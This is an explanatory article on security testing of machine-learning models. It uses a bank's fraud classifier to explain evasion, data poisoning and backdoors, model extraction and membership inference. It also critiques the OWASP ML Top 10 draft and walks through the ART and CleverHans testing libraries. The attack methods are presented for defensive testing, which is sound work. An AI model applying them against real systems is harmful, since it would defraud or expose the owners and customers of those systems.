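# Machine-learning security testing tools and the OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10

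## What does a security test of a machine-learning model look for?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. In a security test, the model's owner or a hired tester attacks the model to find out how someone could deliberately make it fail. The tester alters inputs, tampers with training examples or sends the model long series of queries, then measures how often the manipulation worked and how large it had to be.

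The field behind such tests is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community of volunteers that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10, a 2023 draft, lists ten security issues that people who build or run machine-learning systems should know. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library for running attacks on a model so its owner can measure some of the damage.

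### A classifier that flags fraudulent payments

Suppose a bank wants a model that flags fraudulent card payments. It starts with a table of past payments, where each row holds the amount, time, merchant, summaries of the cardholder's usual spending, and a label, fraud or legitimate, that came from an investigator or a customer's complaint. During training, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to minimise a loss, a number that grows with the model's mistakes on those rows. Engineers then deploy the finished model, a file of numbers and some code, by installing it in the payment system. The model gives each new payment a score, and the bank declines payments above some threshold or passes them to an investigator. Because customers and thieves change their habits, the bank periodically retrains the model on recent payments.

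An attacker can target the model at each of these points. During training, the danger comes from anyone who can add records to the table, change labels, or edit the training code or a third-party library it depends on. At deployment, a supplier or an intruder can change the model by swapping or editing its file, without touching any payment records. Once the model is in use, a thief with a stolen card can send it a payment of their own design and see what happens. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that stolen cards cost money, and that investigators may still block a card after its payment has gone through, so an accepted payment is weak evidence that the trick worked.

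### The four threats

ART groups its attacks under four threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. Version 1.4 was the first to cover all four, according to IBM Research's 2020 release post, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. Each threat harms at least one of three properties: integrity (the system does what its owner intends), confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (users get timely and reliable service).

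Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is an adversarial example. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here x is the original input, written as n numbers scaled to between 0 and 1, δ is the change, C(x) is the class the model assigns to x, and ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change, measured by one of several norms. The attacker wants the smallest change that alters the assigned class and keeps the input valid. Testers often instead fix the largest change they will allow, called the perturbation budget (epsilon, or ε), and look for an adversarial example within it.

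The emphasis on small changes comes from image recognition, where a person looking at the altered picture should still see the same thing. A payment thief, by contrast, can change the amount and the hour freely, provided the payment stays valid and still earns them something. This harms integrity, since the model lets through fraud that the bank installed it to stop. Lunghi and colleagues also mention the reverse case, in which an attacker harms availability by provoking false alarms until the system turns away honest customers.

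Poisoning means changing the training data, or the model itself, so that the resulting model misbehaves. Some attackers just want the model to perform badly, which harms availability because the bank has to switch off a detector it can no longer rely on. Subtler attacks harm integrity. Targeted poisoning makes the model go wrong on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes it misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd amount at one type of shop. The model performs much as before on all other payments, so an ordinary quality check does not reveal the backdoor.

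Lunghi and colleagues thought it extremely hard for a thief to tamper with a bank's training data, since the data are generally not online and even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to add enough payments to matter among the many that a payment system handles every day. They concede that retraining weakens this argument, because recent payments can weigh disproportionately in the new model. Ventura's 2021–22 master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, describes an attack in which the thief makes fraudulent payments that the current model accepts, the bank files them as legitimate, and the next model learns from them. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) ran a poisoning attack against several fraud detectors on two real bank datasets and report that it worked even when the attacker knew very little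 about the target. These experiments on datasets make the attack credible but don't show how often it would be practical for a thief.

Model extraction is building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that exact recovery is impossible, so attackers settle for a copy that performs about as well at the same task. This harms confidentiality, because the bank used money and private data to build a model it meant to keep to itself. More practically, a thief can try thousands of payments on the copy without risking a card, then send the bank only the ones that pass.

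Inference attacks breach confidentiality by using a trained model to learn about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker determines whether a given record was in the training data. For the payment model, that could reveal that a certain person banks there. In a more serious example from IBM Research, a person's presence in the training data lets an attacker deduce that they have a disease. Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from a model's outputs or parameters, usually as a composite. When IBM Research inverted a model that reads handwritten digits, it got a typical image of each of the ten digits. ART also includes attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows part of a record works out the rest, such as a salary.

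In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues instead sort attacks on predictive models, which classify or forecast, first by harm and then by method. They call the third harm "privacy", whether the secret is a customer's record or the model's own parameters. Conventional security writing calls it "confidentiality". The taxonomy also includes energy-latency attacks, in which an attacker sends inputs that increase a model's computing time and power consumption. These attacks harm availability and don't clearly fit any of ART's four categories.

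### Which attacker?

A test result means little unless the reader knows the tester's threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

In the payment case, the attacker's goal is easy to define. The attacker wants fraud to pass as legitimate, and with only two classes, any wrong answer on a fraudulent payment achieves that. When a model has many classes, the tester has to specify whether the attacker needs one particular class (a targeted attack) or any wrong class (an untargeted attack).

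In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient shows in which direction and how strongly the output will respond to a change in each number of the input, so the attacker can compute which changes to make. In a black-box test, the attacker sees neither and can only send inputs and read the answers. Real attackers rarely have white-box access. Owners still run white-box tests because they already have the model file and because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, the purpose is to see how the model performs against a worst-case adversary.

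Many cases fall in between, and the labels are used inconsistently. Lunghi and colleagues summarise a 2020 study of banking fraud by Michele Carminati and others in which the "black-box" thief knows a card's earlier payments and has a dataset similar to the bank's. That is much more than a black-box attacker has under NIST's definition. A report that gives only the label therefore omits details the reader needs about what the attacker knows and has.

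Secrecy protects a model less than one would hope, because an attacker can train a substitute model, attack that one with full access, and send the resulting adversarial examples to the real target. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for payments because many banks use decision trees, which have no gradients for an attacker to follow. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that adversarial card payments built with a gradient-based attack remained effective against non-gradient models.

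A careless test of the payment model is most likely to go wrong on the attacker's capabilities, the last part of the threat model. Vassilev and colleagues list six categories of capability, including control over training data, control over source code, control over inputs at the time of use, and query access. The result of a test depends on the details within these categories. For example, a thief can choose the amount and time of a payment, but cannot edit the bank's own figure for recent fraud at a given shop terminal, and probably does not know it.

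In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details matter. They trained a small neural network on Lending Club loan records to predict default. An attack that could alter every field flipped thousands of predictions, but nearly all the altered records were invalid because the monthly instalment did not fit the loan's amount, interest rate and term. A lender could reject those records before the model scored them. Only 3.7 records, on average over three runs, both flipped the prediction and were valid, so a tester who stopped there would have called the model safe. The researchers then built the validity rules into the attack, correcting the instalment after every step, and froze the fields that a borrower cannot edit. With the same perturbation budget, the count rose to 2,832.3.

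On a set of online card payments, freezing fields had the opposite effect. With valid categories enforced and every field open to change, the attack produced 93.7 valid successes. That fell to 4.3 when the attacker could change only the fields a real one would plausibly control. Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the predictive signal lies. A model that relies on fields the attacker controls is much more vulnerable than one that relies on the bank's internal records. They measure the attack budget in standardised units, not money, so the counts do not show what either attack would cost a thief.

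### Penetration tests and accuracy tests

In a conventional penetration test, a team looks for flaws in software and its configuration, such as an unpatched server, a guessable password, or a web form that lets a stranger run database commands. Each finding is a fault that somebody can usually repair. The payment model may contain no such flaw. Its code runs exactly as its programmers intended even when it scores an adversarial example as harmless, because the weakness lies in what the model learned and not in a line of code that someone could correct. Engineers can retrain the model with defences in place, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that many of these defences are based on the observation that they appear to work, and that new attack techniques may defeat them.

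The NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity, but a bank needs to test both the platform and the model. A penetration test might reveal that an outsider can write to the table of past payments, but the bank needs a poisoning test to estimate what that outsider could then do to the model.

An accuracy test examines the model with inputs that nobody has manipulated. It usually measures clean accuracy, the share of these inputs that the model classifies correctly. This figure can be misleading even without an attack. In one public set of 284,807 card payments that Zeng and colleagues use, 0.17% are fraudulent, so a model that never flags anything is 99.83% accurate.

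They rely instead on PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when a model ranks frauds above honest payments. On a set of simulated card payments, their undefended network scored 0.626 on clean data. Under an attack that could alter any field, the score fell to 0.005, though none of the successful records was valid. Under an attack that kept the records valid and changed only fields a thief controls, it fell to 0.501. The second drop is far smaller but should worry a bank more, and testing only on clean data would have missed both.

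### What a list does and what a library does

Teams can read OWASP's list before they run any tests. OWASP describes it as an overview of the top ten security issues of machine-learning systems, written mainly for developers, machine-learning engineers and application security experts. Besides attacks on the model, it covers what OWASP calls "non-adversarial scenarios", such as security hygiene in the workflows engineers use to build and run these systems. A team with a payment classifier can use the list to ask who is allowed to write to the table of past payments, where the model file came from, and who can see the scores. The answers may be alarming, but finding them does not involve measuring how the classifier behaves.

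The team can use ART to measure how well the model resists attacks. They connect the model to the library, choose an attack and its settings, and run the resulting altered payments through the model. This gives a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the attacks in the test, or an attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reached its goal. Either figure applies only to that model, the attacks tested and the threat model assumed. A library cannot determine whether a clerk at the bank is able to relabel frauds as legitimate, but if one is, a poisoning test can estimate how many relabelled rows it would take to do damage.

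## What is on the OWASP machine-learning list, and how sound is it?

The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 (OWASP ML list) exists only as a draft, v0.3. It gives each of ten risks a code from ML01:2023 to ML10:2023, a definition, some countermeasures, a small chart of scores and one or two invented scenarios (OWASP, 2023).

| Entry | Definition | Example scenario | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
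| ML01 Input Manipulation Attack | An attacker deliberately alters input data to mislead the model. The term includes adversarial attacks. | Tiny changes to a picture of a cat make a classifier call it a dog. Crafted network packets slip past an intrusion detector. | Adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), robust model designs, input validation |
| ML02 Data Poisoning Attack | An attacker manipulates the training data so that the model behaves undesirably. | An intruder adds mislabelled emails to a spam filter's training data, or bribes the people who label them. | Data validation, several labellers, access control, anomaly detection, ensembles (several models that predict together) |
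| ML03 Model Inversion Attack | An attacker reverse-engineers the model to extract information from it. | An attacker recovers personal details from a face recognition model. An advertiser disguises its bots as people. | Access control, input validation, logging, monitoring, retraining |
| ML04 Membership Inference Attack | An attacker manipulates the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information. | An attacker works out whether someone's financial record was in the training data. | Noise in the outputs, differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result), regularisation (a penalty that discourages memorising), less training data |
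| ML05 Model Theft | An attacker gains access to the model's parameters. | A competitor reverse-engineers a company's model from its binary code, or from its training data and algorithm. | Encryption, access control, obfuscation, watermarks, legal protection, monitoring |
| ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks | An attacker modifies or replaces a library, a model or associated data that the system uses. | A company installs a doctored copy of NumPy or Scikit-learn, two common Python libraries, from a public repository. | Signature checks, vetted repositories, code review, isolated environments |
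| ML07 Transfer Learning Attack | An attacker trains a model on one task, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on another so that it misbehaves. | A face recognition system takes over what a model learned from manipulated photographs, and lets the attacker in. | Trusted training data, model isolation, differential privacy, audits |
| ML08 Model Skewing | An attacker manipulates the distribution of the training data so that the model behaves undesirably. | A loan applicant puts false records into the feedback that a lender uses to update its model. | Access control, authenticated feedback, data cleaning, anomaly detection |
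| ML09 Output Integrity Attack | An attacker modifies the model's output to change its behaviour or harm the system around it. | An intruder alters the diagnoses that a hospital's model returns. | Digital signatures, encrypted channels, tamper-evident logs |
| ML10 Model Poisoning | An attacker manipulates the model's parameters so that it behaves undesirably. | An attacker alters a bank's cheque reader so that it takes a 5 for a 2. | Regularisation, robust design, cryptographic protection of the parameters |

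Most of the OWASP list maps onto the four threats in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. ML01 is evasion, ML05 is roughly extraction, ML03 and ML04 are inference, and ML02, ML07, ML08 and ML10 are poisoning.

ML06 and ML09 are closer to ordinary software security, and they are the clearest examples of the list covering security hygiene. In an ML09 attack on the bank from the previous section, an intruder intercepts the fraud model's output on its way to the payment system and changes "decline" to "accept". The model scored the payment correctly, and nobody tampered with the model itself. Much of the advice elsewhere in the table also concerns hygiene, such as controlling who can write to the data, restricting who can read the model file, and keeping logs.

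The OWASP list is meant mainly for developers, engineers and security experts. OWASP promised to state, where appropriate, how much technical knowledge readers need, but none of the ten entries in v0.3 includes this information.

### A draft since 2023

OWASP had tried a similar project before. Talal Albacha and Sebastien Deleersnyder led the OWASP Top 5 Machine Learning Risks, whose news entries on OWASP's archived wiki run from September 2017 to June 2018. They were particularly worried about the learning phase, when an adversary can corrupt what a model learns. They planned to release a new list every year after drafting it, collecting community responses and validating it at a security conference, but the archived page lists the download as "TBD".

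Sagar Bhure and Shain Singh contributed the initial version of the current list, according to a Japanese translation of OWASP's project page. Draft v0.3 names them and Rob van der Veer as lead authors. OWASP's *リーダー*, a Japanese translation of the project's leaders page, lists Singh, Bhure and Ben Kereopa-Yorke, and no longer includes van der Veer.

The names of the entries have also changed. In August 2023, Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* listed ML01 as "Adversarial Attack". In v0.3 it is "Input Manipulation Attack", a broader term that includes adversarial attacks. ML06 is "AI Supply Chain Attacks" in v0.3 but "ML Supply Chain Attacks" in the translated project page, where the file name still contains the older "ai". Citations should therefore give the version as well as the entry's code.

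In July 2026 OWASP still described the list on its page as a draft that "is being modified frequently". There appears to be no numbered release after v0.3. The project carries OWASP's "Incubator" label, which marks projects at an early stage. Three years is a long time for a list to remain a draft, and that affects how leniently it should be judged.

### The scores

Each OWASP entry has a chart with three columns, headed "threat agents and attack vectors", "security weakness", and "impact". The columns contain five numbers in total, most with a one-word label.

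| Entry | Exploitability | ML application specific | ML operations specific | Detectability | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML01 Input manipulation | 5, Easy | 4 | 3 | 3, Moderate | 5, Difficult |
| ML02 Data poisoning | 3, Moderate | 4 | 3 | 2, Difficult | 4, Moderate |
| ML03 Model inversion | 4, Moderate | 5 | 3 | 2, Difficult | 4, Moderate |
| ML04 Membership inference | 4, Moderate | 5 | 3 | 3, Moderate | 4, Moderate |
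| ML05 Model theft | 4, Moderate | 4 | 3 | 3, Moderate | 4, Moderate |
| ML06 Supply chain | 5, Easy | 5 | 3 | 5, Easy | 4, Moderate |
| ML07 Transfer learning | 5, Easy | 4 | 3 | 1, Difficult | 5, Difficult |
| ML08 Model skewing | 5, Easy | 4 | 3 | 2, Difficult | 5, Difficult |
| ML09 Output integrity | 5, Easy | 4 | 4 | 3, Moderate | 3, Moderate |
| ML10 Model poisoning | 5, Easy | 4 | 4 | 3, Moderate | 3, Moderate |

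Some labels cover two numbers. Both 3 and 4 are "Moderate", and for detectability both 1 and 2 are "Difficult". Two people rating their team's system can therefore agree on the label but choose different numbers, and the draft has nothing to settle which number is right.

"Technical" is the oddest column. For at least ML01 and ML08, OWASP uses it to rate the difficulty of the attack, although it is listed under impact, where a reader would expect 5 to mean the worst technical damage. OWASP explains the 5 for ML01 by the knowledge of deep learning and image processing that the attack requires, and the 5 for ML08 by the complexity of manipulating training data. Exploitability already appears to cover difficulty, so ML01, ML07 and ML08 are each rated both easy (exploitability 5) and difficult (technical 5). The actual impact, such as financial loss or damage to reputation, is described only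 in words and has no score.

The explanations of the "ML application specific" rating also differ between entries. For ML07, the rating of 4 reflects significant harm to the model and the organisation, while for ML08 it reflects the attacker's clear understanding of the project. Most entries have no explanation for this rating.

Some scores also conflict with the accompanying text. OWASP rates ML06 the easiest of the ten to detect, with a detectability score of 5, but warns in its scenario that a doctored package "can go unnoticed for a long time".

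Data poisoning comes second on the list although its exploitability score, 3, is the lowest of the ten. That could be reasonable if poisoning did more damage than the other attacks, or happened more often, but the charts have no score for either. No simple sum of the exploitability, detectability and "technical" scores reproduces the list's order either. Adding the three as they stand puts the supply chain first with 14 and data poisoning last with 9. Reversing the detectability scale, so that attacks that are harder to detect count as worse, puts transfer learning first with 15 and the supply chain last with 10. Reversing "technical" as well, on the grounds that a difficult attack is less of a risk, doesn't put ML01 first either.

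OWASP documents no ranking method for the list. It describes no vote, survey or set of incidents, and doesn't claim that the numbering runs from the worst risk down. By contrast, OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications combined practitioners' votes, weighted at 75%, with data from 6,639 incidents, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). An entry's position on the machine-learning list is therefore no evidence of how urgent the risk is, and a team with money for two tests has no reason to pick ML01 and ML02 because they come first.

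### Membership inference, theft and inversion

Faulty scores are easy to ignore, but a faulty definition does more harm because it can lead a team to defend the wrong thing. ML04 has the worst definition on the list.

OWASP defines membership inference as an attack that manipulates the training data to make the model expose sensitive information, which would be a kind of poisoning. In the accepted definition, which MIT's *Data Privacy and Security* sets out formally, an attacker with access to a model tries to find out whether a particular pair of input and label was in its training data. The model's outputs may be enough for this, without any change to the training data. Tampering with the data may make the leak worse, but membership inference doesn't require it.

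The OWASP definition suggests guarding the bank's table of past payments against changes. Even if the bank did this perfectly, the scores that the finished model returns could still reveal who its customers are.

The rest of the ML04 entry is only partly sound. Its scenario gives the attacker the right goal, which is to learn whether a given person's record was in the training data. But the attacker obtains the records from a financial organisation, trains a model on them and then queries that model, when anyone who has the records could look the person up directly. Adding noise to the outputs, differential privacy and regularisation are sensible defences against an actual membership inference attack. OWASP also recommends shuffling the training data, which doesn't help because reordering the records doesn't change which ones are in the set. Reducing the amount of training data, another of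 its recommendations, may backfire because a model with fewer examples tends to memorise more of them, which is the overfitting that regularisation is meant to reduce.

ML05 defines model theft too narrowly, as gaining access to the model's parameters. That covers an intruder who copies the model file but fits poorly with extraction, for which an attacker needs only the model's answers to queries. The OWASP AI Exchange, OWASP's longer guide to AI threats, includes this route in *2. Input threats*, which lists model exfiltration among the attacks that work through inputs to a deployed system.

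The countermeasures for ML05, model theft, follow the narrow definition. Encryption and two-factor authentication protect the model file but do little against a paying customer who copies the model by sending a hundred thousand ordinary-looking queries. Of the seven measures, only monitoring the model's use is likely to detect this. OWASP also recommends regular backups so that the owner can recover the model after a theft, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so backups are a remedy for deletion or sabotage rather than copying.

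ML03 has a vague definition and one scenario that belongs under ML01. In that scenario, an advertiser wants its bots to click on advertisements without being caught by the advertising platform's bot-detection model. The advertiser trains its own bot detector, uses it to work out how the platform's detector decides, and adjusts the bots until they pass for people. This is evasion by transfer, because the advertiser uses a substitute model to get a wrong classification from the platform's model. OWASP calls it inversion, but the advertiser isn't trying to learn anything about the platform's training data. A tester who followed the scenario and ran an inversion attack would not find out whether bots can evade the platform's detector.

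In the other ML03 scenario, an attacker feeds pictures of people to a face recognition model and recovers their names, addresses or social security numbers from its predictions. The model could plausibly output a name, but an address would more likely come from a customer database connected to the model, in which case the fault lies with whoever connected the database.

The ML03 countermeasures also need some care. To prevent model inversion, OWASP suggests making the model more transparent, including by logging and by letting users inspect its internal representations. Logging helps the defender, but access to the internal representations could help an attacker at least as much as the defender. OWASP also says that retraining can "prevent the information leaked by model inversion attacks from becoming outdated". Read literally, this means that retraining keeps the leaked information current,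 which would help the attacker. OWASP presumably meant that retraining makes the leaked information outdated.

ML06 contains a smaller mistake of this kind. It lists "PEP 476" among the tools for verifying a package before installation, but PEP 476 is a proposal that made Python check web servers' certificates by default. That check can help confirm which server a package came from, but not whether someone tampered with the package before it reached the server.

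### Four entries for poisoning

ML02, ML07, ML08 and ML10 overlap so much that one attack can fall under several of them. Suppose a bank downloads a face recognition model that a stranger trained on doctored photographs, then fine-tunes it for customer logins. This attack falls under ML02 because somebody manipulated the training data, ML07 because the fault passed from one task to another, and ML06 because the bank relied on a third party's tampered model. If the stranger had edited the parameters directly, ML10 would apply as well.

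The definitions don't clearly separate ML02 from ML08 and ML10. ML02 covers manipulation of the training data and ML08 covers manipulation of its distribution, but an attacker who adds or relabels records usually changes the distribution too. In the ML10 scenario, the attacker changes a cheque reader's parameters either directly or by altering images in the training dataset, and the second method also fits ML02.

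The feedback loop sets ML08 apart, but it appears only in the countermeasures and scenario. Many models learn from the results of their own decisions, so an outsider who can influence those results doesn't need to break into the database. This useful distinction may explain why OWASP scores model skewing at 5 for exploitability and data poisoning at 3, since a loan applicant can perhaps reach a feedback form more easily than a data store. However, OWASP doesn't give that reason in its chart, and the scenario is confusing. The false feedback indicates that the lender approved risky applicants in the past, whereas a model of creditworthiness would normally learn from whether borrowers repaid.

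The overlap matters little in a general discussion, but it matters when a team counts entries. A single poisoning experiment might fall under four of the ten entries, and a tally of incidents by entry will depend on who sorted them.

The overlap also scatters advice across entries. In the ML10 chart, OWASP lists weak access controls and poor logging as the weaknesses behind model poisoning, but the entry's three countermeasures omit logging and mention unauthorised access only under cryptography. ML08 gives fuller advice on both. The first countermeasure in ML10 is regularisation, which works during training and cannot protect against an intruder who edits the finished model file.

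Of the poisoning entries, ML02 has the most thorough advice: data checks, several labellers, access limits and audits. It also lists validating the model on separate data, but this will usually miss a backdoor unless the validation set contains the trigger.

### What the draft status excuses

The list can fairly be defended against these criticisms. In one version of the project's introductory file, OWASP gives the aim as a "standard awareness document" for developers and security practitioners. Such a document succeeds if a developer who had never thought about feedback loops starts to worry about them. Volunteers write the list and invite corrections. Beneath every chart, OWASP warns that the scores are a sample for one scenario and that the real assessment depends on the system.

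That warning largely resolves the complaints about the numbers. If the exploitability score of 5 for ML07 only illustrates one invented face recognition system, it makes little sense to compare it with the 3 for a spam filter in ML02. But the warning also means that the scores can't justify the order of the list or be copied into a company's risk register. Each team has to make its own assessment, preferably starting with a scale that separates the difficulty of an attack from the damage it does.

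The definitions are harder to excuse on the same grounds. A wrong definition is wrong in every scenario, and the newcomers who most need an awareness document are the least able to spot the mistake. They have nothing in draft v0.3 to check it against, since the references under the entries are blank and the glossary has a heading for each letter but no terms.

Other organisations have also begun to build on the draft. *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, part of an AI governance framework from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, cites ML02, ML06, ML07 and ML09. It introduces the list as the "ten most critical security risks for machine learning systems" and doesn't mention that the list is a draft. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, cites the list as a source for *data poisoning*, a page of its draft requirements for AI systems. Neither use is unreasonable,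 and neither depends on the faulty definition in ML04. But a bank that finds the list in a governance framework may well assume that someone has established that these are the ten worst risks.

### The Berryville analysis

An older document takes a more systematic approach. In January 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group that works on machine-learning security, published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, which looks for weaknesses in a system's design before anyone attacks it. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) divided a generic machine-learning system into nine components, asked what could go wrong with each, and identified 78 risks.

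The components are raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm (the process that runs the finished model) and outputs. McGraw and colleagues map the scheme onto Google's translation model of the time to show that it fits real systems. It fits the bank's fraud model just as well. Card payments and customers' complaints are the raw data, the code that joins and labels them is dataset assembly, a new payment is an input, and the fraud score is an output.

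McGraw and colleagues then pick their own top ten. In order, these are adversarial examples, data poisoning, online system manipulation (misleading a system that keeps learning while in use), transfer learning attacks, data confidentiality, data trustworthiness, reproducibility, overfitting, encoding integrity and output integrity. Six of them have rough counterparts on the OWASP ML list, and two of the names, transfer learning attack and output integrity, are nearly identical. The references in v0.3 are blank, so it is unclear whether Bhure and Singh drew on the earlier work.

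The Berryville wording is sometimes clearer. In its transfer learning attack, someone unknowingly fine-tunes a compromised base model for their own purpose. In OWASP's version, the attacker does both the training and the fine-tuning, which leaves out the victim the attack depends on. On output integrity, McGraw and colleagues explain that machine learning makes an old problem worse because people don't really understand how a model reaches its answers, so they are less likely to notice a forged one.

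The larger difference is that the Berryville analysis includes flaws that engineers introduce with good intentions. In one example, a classifier for pictures of dogs and cats also receives data about the camera. If the dogs in the training set come from high-resolution stock photographs and the cats from Facebook memes, the model may learn to classify pictures by the camera data instead of the animal. This flaw arises without an attack, but an attacker who can edit the camera data could then easily fool the classifier.

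Another example is the loop in which a model's outputs become its inputs. McGraw and colleagues repeat a rumour that Google's translator once learned from web pages it had translated itself. The bank has such a loop whenever payments that its model accepted are used to train it as examples of honest payments, and Ventura's attack on fraud detectors exploited this kind of loop.

The Berryville analysis's ranking is not much better than OWASP's. McGraw and colleagues list the ten risks they believe are the main ones, after considering the system as a whole, and give no incident data. They rank adversarial examples first but concede that these may get a disproportionate share of attention. Their list omits model theft and tampered software libraries, which are both on the OWASP ML list. The analysis dates from 2020, and the institute has since written a separate one for language models, which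 appears in the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References*.

McGraw and colleagues themselves call their full list of 78 entries "dauntingly large", and a team with only an afternoon will get further with ten entries. But working component by component leads to more precise questions. For data poisoning, for instance, they tell engineers to work out how much of the training data an attacker could influence, and how strongly. The bank can estimate that share from its own records and use it to set the size of a poisoning test.

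## What do the testing libraries contain, and which are still maintained?

A bank that has worked out how many rows an attacker could poison still needs code to run the attack. Its engineers could write that code from a published paper, but a poorly written attack finds fewer of the model's failures than a careful one, which makes the model look safer than it is.

CleverHans, a Python library written by researchers from Pennsylvania State University, Google and elsewhere, gives laboratories the same attack code so that they can compare their scores. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) point out in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that high accuracy under attack may mean a robust model or merely a weak implementation of the attack, so scores aren't comparable when each laboratory writes its own code. Version 2.1.0 has eleven attacks, all of them evasion,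 and one defence, adversarial training.

Papernot and colleagues also say that testers should report the version of the library, the attacks and every setting. In their sample sentence, accuracy is 97.9% on a test set altered by one named attack with ε at 0.3. If a bug fix changes benchmark results, the developers raise the first digit of the version number to show that new scores should not be compared with old ones.

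Papernot and colleagues go too far in promising users that "a high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model". Shared code rules out bugs in a user's own implementation of an attack, but all eleven attacks may still be poorly suited to the model being tested, and implementations of the same attack differ in strength between libraries.

### ART: one wrapper, many frameworks

Machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn each have their own commands. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) places the model inside a wrapper object so that developers don't have to rewrite every attack for each framework. The wrapper is called a classifier in version 1.0 and an estimator in later versions. The attack code calls the wrapper, which translates the call for the framework.

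How much the wrapper can offer depends on the model. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, describe a basic class to which they add further abilities:

- Every wrapped classifier has a predict method. For n inputs and K classes it returns an n × K table of probabilities or raw scores, which is enough for a black-box attack.
- Models with gradients get two more methods, one for the gradient of the loss and one for the gradients of the class outputs, both with respect to the input. White-box attacks generally need one or the other.
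- Neural networks also expose their activations, the intermediate values that each layer computes. ART's activation clustering uses these to look for backdoored training examples.
- Decision trees have a class of their own, and ART includes an attack written for them.

Another wrapper takes a plain Python function, so a bank can test a supplier's fraud model that it can only query over a network. If the bank's own model is a set of decision trees, the bank can run the black-box attacks and the tree attack on it, but needs a substitute model for a gradient-based attack.

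Version 1.0 included only evasion attacks and a detector for poisoning. Later versions added poisoning, extraction and inference attacks. Among the evasion attacks, projected gradient descent and DeepFool use the model's gradients, ZOO estimates gradients from the model's scores, and HopSkipJump needs only the predicted class. The poisoning attacks include several ways of planting a backdoor. For extraction, Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets train a copy of the target model on its outputs. The inference attacks cover membership inference, model inversion and attribute inference.

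ART's defences fall into five groups. Preprocessors clean up an input before the model receives it, for example by compressing an image as a JPEG. Trainers change how the model learns, for example through adversarial training. Transformers produce a hardened model from an existing one, postprocessors make the outputs less precise, for example by rounding them, so that they reveal less, and detectors flag suspicious inputs or training data. Inclusion in the library doesn't show that a defence works, because researchers also use ART to attack defences.

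ART also contains robustness metrics. Empirical robustness measures how much a chosen attack had to change the inputs, so the result depends on the attack. CLEVER estimates the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example without running an attack. Another method, for tree ensembles, verifies that no adversarial example lies within a certain distance of an input, which may be useful to a bank that uses these models.

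A Linux Foundation page lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules in ART, while Cankurt's product review *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, updated in March 2026, lists more than 55 attacks and more than 30 defences. Part of the gap may come from counting variants of an attack separately. Few of the attacks will suit a given model, so the total is a poor guide to how many a tester can use.

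### A session with ART

Suppose the bank's fraud detector is a small PyTorch network, and the bank's engineers have kept 1,000 fraudulent payments out of its training data.

The engineers first create the wrapper, giving it the network, the loss function, the number of fields in a payment, the number of classes (two) and the clip values, which are the lowest and highest values an input may take. If the bank normally rescales payments before scoring them, the engineers also supply the numbers to subtract and divide by, and the wrapper applies the same scaling before every operation. A mistake here produces no error message, and the session attacks a model that behaves differently from the one in the payment system. So the engineers run the 1,000 unaltered payments through the wrapper and compare the results with the live model's. Suppose the results match, and the model catches 800 of the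 frauds.

Next they create the attack object from the wrapper and settings such as the perturbation budget, the step size and the number of steps. One call to its generate method returns 1,000 altered payments in the same format as the originals.

ART does not score the attack at this point, so the engineers have to run the altered payments back through predict and count how many the model still catches. If it catches only 500, its robust accuracy on these frauds is 50%, compared with a clean accuracy of 80%. The attack turned 300 of the 800 previously caught frauds into missed ones, a success rate of 37.5%. For the same run, dividing by all 1,000 payments would give a success rate of 30%, and counting every missed fraud as a success would give 50%.

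They also need to check the altered payments themselves. The clip values keep each number within its range, but they don't stop the attack from changing the bank's own record of fraud at a shop terminal. Several of ART's attacks accept a mask that holds chosen fields fixed. Rules that link one field to another, like those for loan instalments in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, are harder to enforce because the tester has to write them into the attack or discard the invalid records afterwards.

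### Foolbox and the smallest change

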